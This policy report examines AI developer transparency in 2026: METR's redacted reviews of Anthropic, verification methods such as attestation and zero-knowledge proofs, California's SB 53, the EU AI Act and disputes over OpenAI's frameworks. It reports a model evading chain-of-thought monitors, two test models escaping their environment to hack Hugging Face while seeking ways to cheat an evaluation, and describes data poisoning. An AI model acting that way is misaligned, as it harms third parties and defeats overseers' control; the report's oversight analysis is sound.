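In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

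METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Outsiders can follow the part of the reasoning that uses a combined index of benchmark scores. On that index, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, or 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models.

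METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. An outside scientist might therefore interpret that material differently, but cannot see it to find out.

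This review also showed that the public and private versions of the August *Risk Report* differed. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public description was accurate about the central estimate but omitted how close it was to two.

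The line mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. So on both misalignment and automated research, a reviewer with the private version was less reassured than the public version would suggest.

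### Who controls the review

The terms of METR's work for Anthropic changed considerably within a few months.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Research skills of Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days of API access with visible reasoning, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
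| October | Misalignment | The internal *Risk Report* | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| November | Speed of AI research | About 11 weeks inside, some 15 interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |

The October review did not have to leave anything out, even though its terms were the harshest, while the November review had to omit most of its best evidence under better terms. A reviewer who sees more confidential material has more to leave out, so deeper access can make a conclusion better supported but harder for others to check.

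Reviewers need a right to disclose what a company has done to their text. If a company vetoes a review, readers may never find out, because they see only the reviews that are published. That Anthropic cut nothing in October is therefore little evidence of how it would treat an unwelcome review. For the November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers still can't see what was redacted under such an arrangement, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

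Other companies' terms have varied too. In an earlier evaluation, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text only for confidential information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on such information. METR warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had no right to approve publication. METR did not design that exercise for robust accountability either.

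Anthropic did let METR publish criticism. In the May review that found the miscounted survey answer, METR also concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR would probably have rejected the claim based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published a second review covering them but recommended that people read the original.

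That is a real but limited negative finding. METR agreed in this review and its later reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low, so none of them tests whether Anthropic would allow publication of a conclusion that one of its models was too dangerous to use.

Payment is less of a problem in these cases than in ordinary auditing. METR (2026) did the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement and took no money for the November one, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR has no fee to lose, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do another evaluation. A government institute such as AISI has its own budget and can publish bad news, as AISI did about Mythos 5, but it too needs a developer's help to test a model without safeguards.

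Even when a company cooperates, time limits how much reviewers can inspect. Two and a half people working for 11 weeks do about 28 weeks of one person's work. In Anthropic's search for incidents, a first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer reading. At one minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them, and Anthropic had Claude read them instead. Anyone reviewing records on this scale has to sample them or rely on AI, and if they rely on AI, somebody has to check how much it misses.

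### Embedded evaluators and verification organisations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its competitors did.

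Permanent access would remove some of the weaknesses of METR's October review. An embedded team could compare a risk report with the logs and return to a question months later. It would depend less on documents the company had picked, and could also examine models before their release or models the company never released.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the standards for financial auditors, METR as a whole would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

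The last objection, that Anthropic could end METR's access, is the most serious. METR's published criticism is evidence that its social ties haven't silenced it, and it could hire more people. But a bank can't remove its supervisors the way Anthropic could remove METR. Embedded evaluators who depend on an invitation are useful investigators, but they are comparable to bank supervisors only if someone other than the company can keep them there.

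One option is to have an independent verification organisation inspect unpublished material. Usually, the proposal is that a government approves private bodies to check developers against set standards and can withdraw approval from those that do poor work. Davies and Bearman recommend that either such an organisation or embedded evaluators repeat their audit of chain-of-thought disclosures. A verification organisation could apply the same test to several companies, which would make their results comparable, and it would not have to negotiate its right to publish each time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, also calls for stronger outside assessment of developers' claims.

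An approved verifier may still not be independent. If developers choose and pay their verifier, they have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the verifier has a reason to be lenient. Few people have the necessary expertise, and people move between developers and verifiers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

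Verifiers also need claims specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants outside teams to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in a company's success could join the argument, and readers could tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

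The November assessment fell well short of that standard, more because of Anthropic's redactions than because of any choice METR made. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, but the argument is still a good reason to be cautious about certificates. An approved organisation that announced only that a developer had passed would give the public less to judge by than METR's reviews do, even if its legal position were stronger.

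### Confirming a fact without revealing the data

Some claims are precise enough for a machine to check. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its model scored 80 per cent on a test without handing over the weights, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train on them. Some processors have a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The two sides could use it as follows:

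1. They agree on a testing program, and both inspect its code.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the protected area, and the tester loads the encrypted questions.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and the weights. This is a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered either of them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the score. The processor signs the score and the fingerprint with a secret key.
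5. The tester checks the signature, and can later ask for the fingerprint of the model that customers use to see whether it matches.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind and ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. The hardware is the weak point. In the 2025 *TEE.fail* attack, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the machine, which a developer would have when testing its model on its own computers.

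A cryptographic proof lets a reviewer check a model's answer without having to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short number that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model privately and produces a proof that the agreed calculation, run on the committed weights, gives the stated answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns that this is true and nothing else about the weights.

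A checker can verify a model's calculation with random spot checks, which take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, the checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results match at most half the time, so the chance that 20 such checks all miss the error is less than one in a million. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, the 20 checks take less than 1 per cent of the work of the full multiplication. The checker sees the numbers in this simple version, but zero-knowledge proofs apply related checks to numbers that stay hidden.

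Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving a single calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to a 1,000-question test would take 250 hours. Proving how a developer trained a model is harder. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, about 1/800 the size of IBM's Granite 3.0 8B.

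Neither method can show that the developer supplied the right data. A proof might confirm that a dataset with a given fingerprint contains none of a test's questions, but the developer could have trained the model on a second dataset as well. Ruling that out would require a proof of the training itself. Calculation also can't settle many claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report*, because they are judgements. A proof could confirm that a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted examples of misbehaviour, but not that the examples resemble what a misaligned model would do.

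## What the law makes developers disclose

Anthropic can end METR's access to its records, but it must make the disclosures the law requires. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Since August, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the EU's disclosure rules. These laws cover only part of what the Transparency Index measures. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to tell the public how much compute, energy or money a model took, and both let companies write much of the safety policy that others will later hold them to.

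### What California requires

California's main law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

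SB 53's compute threshold is high. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B used about 0.6 per cent of the threshold amount, and the final run of Writer's Palmyra X5 used about 1.2 per cent. The two companies that disclosed the most about their compute to the Index would therefore have no obligations under SB 53 for those models. Developers above the threshold do not have to publish their compute, so outsiders cannot always tell whether the law applies to a particular model. The state's Department of Technology must consider this problem when it recommends changes to the law's definitions each year.

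A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using models internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

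Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Only four of the 13 companies in the Index had published risk results with their flagship models, so the requirement is an advance. But the summaries cover only catastrophic risks, so a developer can comply without publishing anything about bias, privacy or mental health.

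Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues proposed a similar 90-day cycle, but they also wanted the public to see a summary. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Each year from 2027, the office will give the legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

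Developers may also cut material from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody has to approve the cuts in advance. As with METR's November review of Anthropic, readers know that something is missing but can't judge how much it matters.

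Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of these rules, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes no transparency report faces no fine under it.

### Training data, Europe and the other states

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about the training data of any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, according to the summary of existing law in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The law has no revenue or compute threshold. The documentation must include a high-level summary that covers, for example, the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

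xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than SB 53. The European Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOPs as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and IBM's small Granite model exceeds that. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", and it also requires the model's developer to assess and reduce that risk.

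Under the Act, developers must publish a summary of their training content on the Commission's form. If the Commission's AI Office asks, they must also provide technical documentation that includes the model's training compute and its known or estimated energy consumption. Only IBM and Writer disclosed those two figures to the Index, so European officials can demand information about leading models that the public has not seen. Developers of open models do not have to provide this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

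The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents where needed to deal with the risks.

| | SB 53 (California) | AB 2013 (California) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOPs |
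| What the public gets | Safety framework; report with each model | Summary of training data | Summary of training content |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | Technical documentation; for systemic-risk models, serious incidents |
| What the developer may leave out | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material, with an explanation | No general exception for trade secrets | Detail that would reveal trade secrets |
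| Who enforces it | Attorney General | The law names nobody | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | The law sets none | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Despite the threat of a fine, the summaries from xAI and Google are vague or incomplete.

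New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three states' laws combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites Illinois's S.B. 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

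### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a loosely worded company policy can become a legal obligation. The first public dispute of this kind concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026 and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out a safeguard its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

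The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, a passage beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" explains that such a model might get round the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control all other risks. Long-range autonomy is, roughly, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

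OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that its wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence Codex had such autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the table, which mentions models escaping OpenAI's controls only in the passage about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, interpreted the rule as the critics do, but qualified this with "probably". Its writer took no part in the later dispute, so the doubt about the rule's meaning was not simply invented in 2026.

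Still, the critics' reading is the more natural one. The requirement is unconditional, and the framework separately lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a possible response when a model has long-range autonomy and High capability in any category. If the cyber rule also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that provision. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. Zvi Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Steven Adler didn't either, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case.

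Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that Codex lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement, including that of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Although OpenAI classed Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, it took the lack of evidence on autonomy as reason enough not to apply the safeguards.

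If the rule did apply, OpenAI came close to conceding that it had not complied. The system card describes monitoring of staff's use of Codex after the fact. OpenAI wrote that this monitoring would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal deployment.

SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow its framework. An honest misunderstanding of its own policy might therefore not protect OpenAI, although a court would first have to decide what the policy meant. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public can't tell whether anyone with legal authority has examined OpenAI's compliance.

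The Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had published the rule in its framework and a candid account of its actions in its system card. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have been much harder to accuse.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU code. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for three of these risks.

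In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three more times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tier in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. The company had assessed the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

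For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the omission makes little difference. Tiers 2 and 3 have almost the same definitions as High and Critical in the older framework, so a reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in tier 3.

The older framework has no category equivalent to loss of control. One mark of a tier 2 model is that it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors. This finding is directly relevant to Astra's tier, but OpenAI has not publicly said which tier it thinks the finding supports.

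The allegation has weaknesses too. OpenAI's framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, so the company could not have published one. The framework commits OpenAI to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of those for loss of control as exploratory. But SB 53 separately requires large developers, whenever they release a model, to summarize the risk assessments made under their frameworks and the results. If OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out, it may have broken that rule. If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that assigning them was not appropriate or practicable.

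Some future accusations will also be harder to make under the new framework. The older one listed safeguards beside each level of capability, and the Codex dispute was about a specific safeguard listed for one level. In the new one, the tiers describe what a model can do, and the developer promises mitigations "as appropriate" without matching them to tiers.

### An incident outside the law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public knows about this because OpenAI disclosed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that the incident triggered no disclosure rule. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

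The reason is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers only these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

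A break-in that injures nobody can't qualify on the first or third ground, and the second ground requires a disaster. The fourth, which requires a model to deceive its own developer, comes closest, since the models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. But a model can break into another company's computers without deceiving its developer. The incident would also have to demonstrate a greater risk of harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

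No other part of the law would have made the incident public. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, and giving an outsider access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. They report risks from internal use in the confidential summaries. Even if the incident had met the threshold, OpenAI would have reported it in confidence to the Office of Emergency Services, which would later have included it in an anonymised yearly total. OpenAI told the public more in its voluntary announcement than SB 53 would have required.

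The break-in also revived the February dispute. Fortune (July 2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI had argued that Codex did not need these safeguards.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against the year before. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define such incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, to stop models from getting round a company's internal controls.

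This definition would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody was hurt. However, people outside the company would learn nothing from a duty to monitor alone. Its value for transparency would depend on what developers had to report, and to whom.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI, argued that the proposal could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI has the staff and systems to absorb the cost, while younger companies may not. OpenAI made the same point to Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state requirements. The objection would be strong if the new duties applied to every developer, but if they applied only above $500 million in revenue, as most of SB 53 does,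 start-ups would be exempt until they had grown large. Kimura also accepted that such protections may be necessary as models become more capable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the law's narrowness. He thinks Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which critics considered technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. An analysis for the California State Assembly said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach".

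Closing the gap will probably require new legislation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final version of SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to make rules under it and relies instead on recommendations from the Department of Technology. Those recommendations must cover which models and developers the law applies to, but they need not cover what counts as a critical safety incident.

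### Trust without much verification

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) sets out the case for basing a law on the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to California in 2025. Legislators who act before they understand a fast-moving technology may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law can resolve this dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions. Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and public bodies then verify their claims.

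SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers' disclosures than on verifying them. The Office of Emergency Services has to review developers' incident reports, but no official has the routine job of checking whether a framework is adequate or a published risk summary is true. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any. The Attorney General can act on a complaint from an employee or a watchdog, but this only helps investigate suspected breaches, not find them systematically. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen outside assessment and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

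For now, groups such as the Midas Project do much of the public checking. Besides OpenAI, Gallagher criticises Google, xAI and Anthropic. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, raising its score on a difficult reasoning test to 84.6 per cent, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

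That is an inference, and the Midas Project is not a neutral source, because it campaigns for stricter rules. But the case exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law requires a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but it leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

xAI's framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so this was not a breach of it, but a similar release today could lead to a fine.

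Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher finds the compliance document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic followed it would probably find that it did, because the document requires so little.

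So making a company's promises enforceable can lead it to promise less. It may also affect how honestly the company judges its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that its binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic gave in. The same incentive exists wherever a company's own test result decides whether it has to slow down, and SB 53 now adds the threat of a legal penalty to the commercial pressure.

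One remedy is for someone other than the developers to write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit supervised by a federal regulator sets the rules, and companies do not write the rules for auditing their own accounts. Dean Ball, who advised the Carnegie group and has since joined OpenAI, says SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a weaker one against minimum standards that an expert body could revise every year. It also isn't a reason to let companies check their own compliance.

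### The federal testing framework

Federal law could displace much of the states' legislation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations for legislation that would override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, they did not propose replacing those laws with federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept incident reports made under a federal rule in place of those required by the state, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

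The federal government already tests some models before release, and the public learns about these tests mostly from developers. For example, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's system card describes the centre's findings in a few sentences and gives no scores.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing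 requirement.

In early November 2026 the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without seeing its terms, outsiders can't tell what developers must hand over, which results would lead officials to delay a model, or whether officials treat competing companies alike.

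## Why developers withhold information

A developer can refuse to answer when no law requires an answer. Wan and colleagues counted how often three companies openly refused in the 2025 Transparency Index. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, Google for 30 and Anthropic for 27. These refusals account for at most about half of the points each company lost. The companies lost the rest by giving incomplete or irrelevant answers.

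In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information all 27 times, that it is "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* shows that Amazon usually gave no reason for withholding facts about data and compute. Google gave different reasons for different facts in its report for Stanford CRFM, so its reasons are the easiest to test.

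| Reason | Company | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors could work out its methods | Google | Compute used to train and run the model |
| Competitors could learn its research spending and plans | Google | Cost of the model |
| Attackers could poison or reconstruct the data | Google | Sources of public, user and human-made data; outside access to the data |
| The industry has no standard method of measurement | Google | Energy, carbon and water |
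| The information is proprietary | Anthropic | Most facts about data, compute and cost, including energy and water |
| Publication could endanger staff, and teams change too often | Anthropic | Organisation chart |

Ten of the 23 companies that the Index team approached have no score. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. Wan and colleagues do not name the tenth. One company said it does not see itself as an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency does not suit firms that sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason. The first reason is hard to accept, because the team approached only developers of prominent foundation models. The third fits poorly with the results, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

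### Trade secrets

A developer may spend millions of dollars on experiments to find out which model size and mixture of data work best. If it published the answer, rivals could use it without paying for the experiments. Google adds that facts which reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. For example, Writer estimated its compute with a formula that relates compute to the numbers of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone who knows two of the three can calculate the third. If Writer had published only its compute (1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs) and its number of training tokens (4 trillion), a rival could still have worked out that the model has about 50 billion active parameters.

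This is a good reason to withhold some of the numbers, but Google withholds all three. If a developer published only its training compute, rounded to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, that figure would fit both a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens and one with 500 billion trained on 17 trillion. A rival could not tell which was right, but the public could see whether the model had passed the EU's or California's legal threshold. The Index requires only one significant figure, so Google could have published a rounded number and still earned the point.

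Google also objects that total compute is an increasingly flawed guide to a model's abilities or risks, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. That is true, and it is a reason to interpret the number carefully, but it doesn't explain why publishing it would do harm.

Anthropic's claim that its energy use is proprietary has some basis, because a rival could use the figure to estimate compute. The Index's sample answer estimates energy by dividing compute by the number of operations a chip can do per megawatt-hour, and a rival could reverse that calculation. The case for withholding water use is much weaker. IBM and Writer used figures for water per kilowatt-hour that differ by a factor of 14, so a rival that knew only a model's water use could make only a very rough guess at its energy use, and an even rougher one at its compute.

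Trade secrets also lose value with time. A developer could therefore wait to publish a model's compute and cost until it replaces the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest delayed publication for internal models. Some companies have accepted the risk of publishing earlier. AI21 Labs, for example, gave the 2024 Index the training compute of its flagship model at the time.

Anthropic also argued that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This may be true, but it concerns the benefit of disclosure, not the harm. A publisher that wants to know how its articles reached a model would benefit from the list even if Anthropic's conduct did not change.

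### Security and data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting text where a developer is likely to collect it, so that the trained model repeats a false claim or misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Google argues that a detailed account of its training data "provides a roadmap for attackers". The argument is strongest for small sources that anyone can edit and that the developer will use again. An attacker who knew that a developer took most of its text in some language from one minor forum could easily poison that part of the data.

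The threat from false claims planted online is real, but keeping training data secret looks like a weak defence against it. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* cites a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that commercial chatbots repeat false claims planted by foreign influencers about a third of the time. NewsGuard supplies IBM with a list of state-backed disinformation sites, so it has an interest in the problem, and some of the chatbots may have found the claims through web searches instead of training. Still, the influencers evidently did not need to know what was in anybody's training data, because they could spread their claims widely and wait for chatbots to pick them up. IBM uses NewsGuard's list to check new data from the web, and it still publishes its own main sources.

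Google also withholds facts that would not help an attacker. Knowing the total size of the training data or the share of each language would not show anyone where to plant a false story, but Google refused to disclose either, without mentioning security. It also refused to name its licensed sources, although an outsider would find it hard to tamper with a publisher's archive. It does explain how website owners can recognise its crawler and keep their pages out of Gemini's training data. Google could disclose the size, the languages and the largest, most obvious sources, and leave out the small ones.

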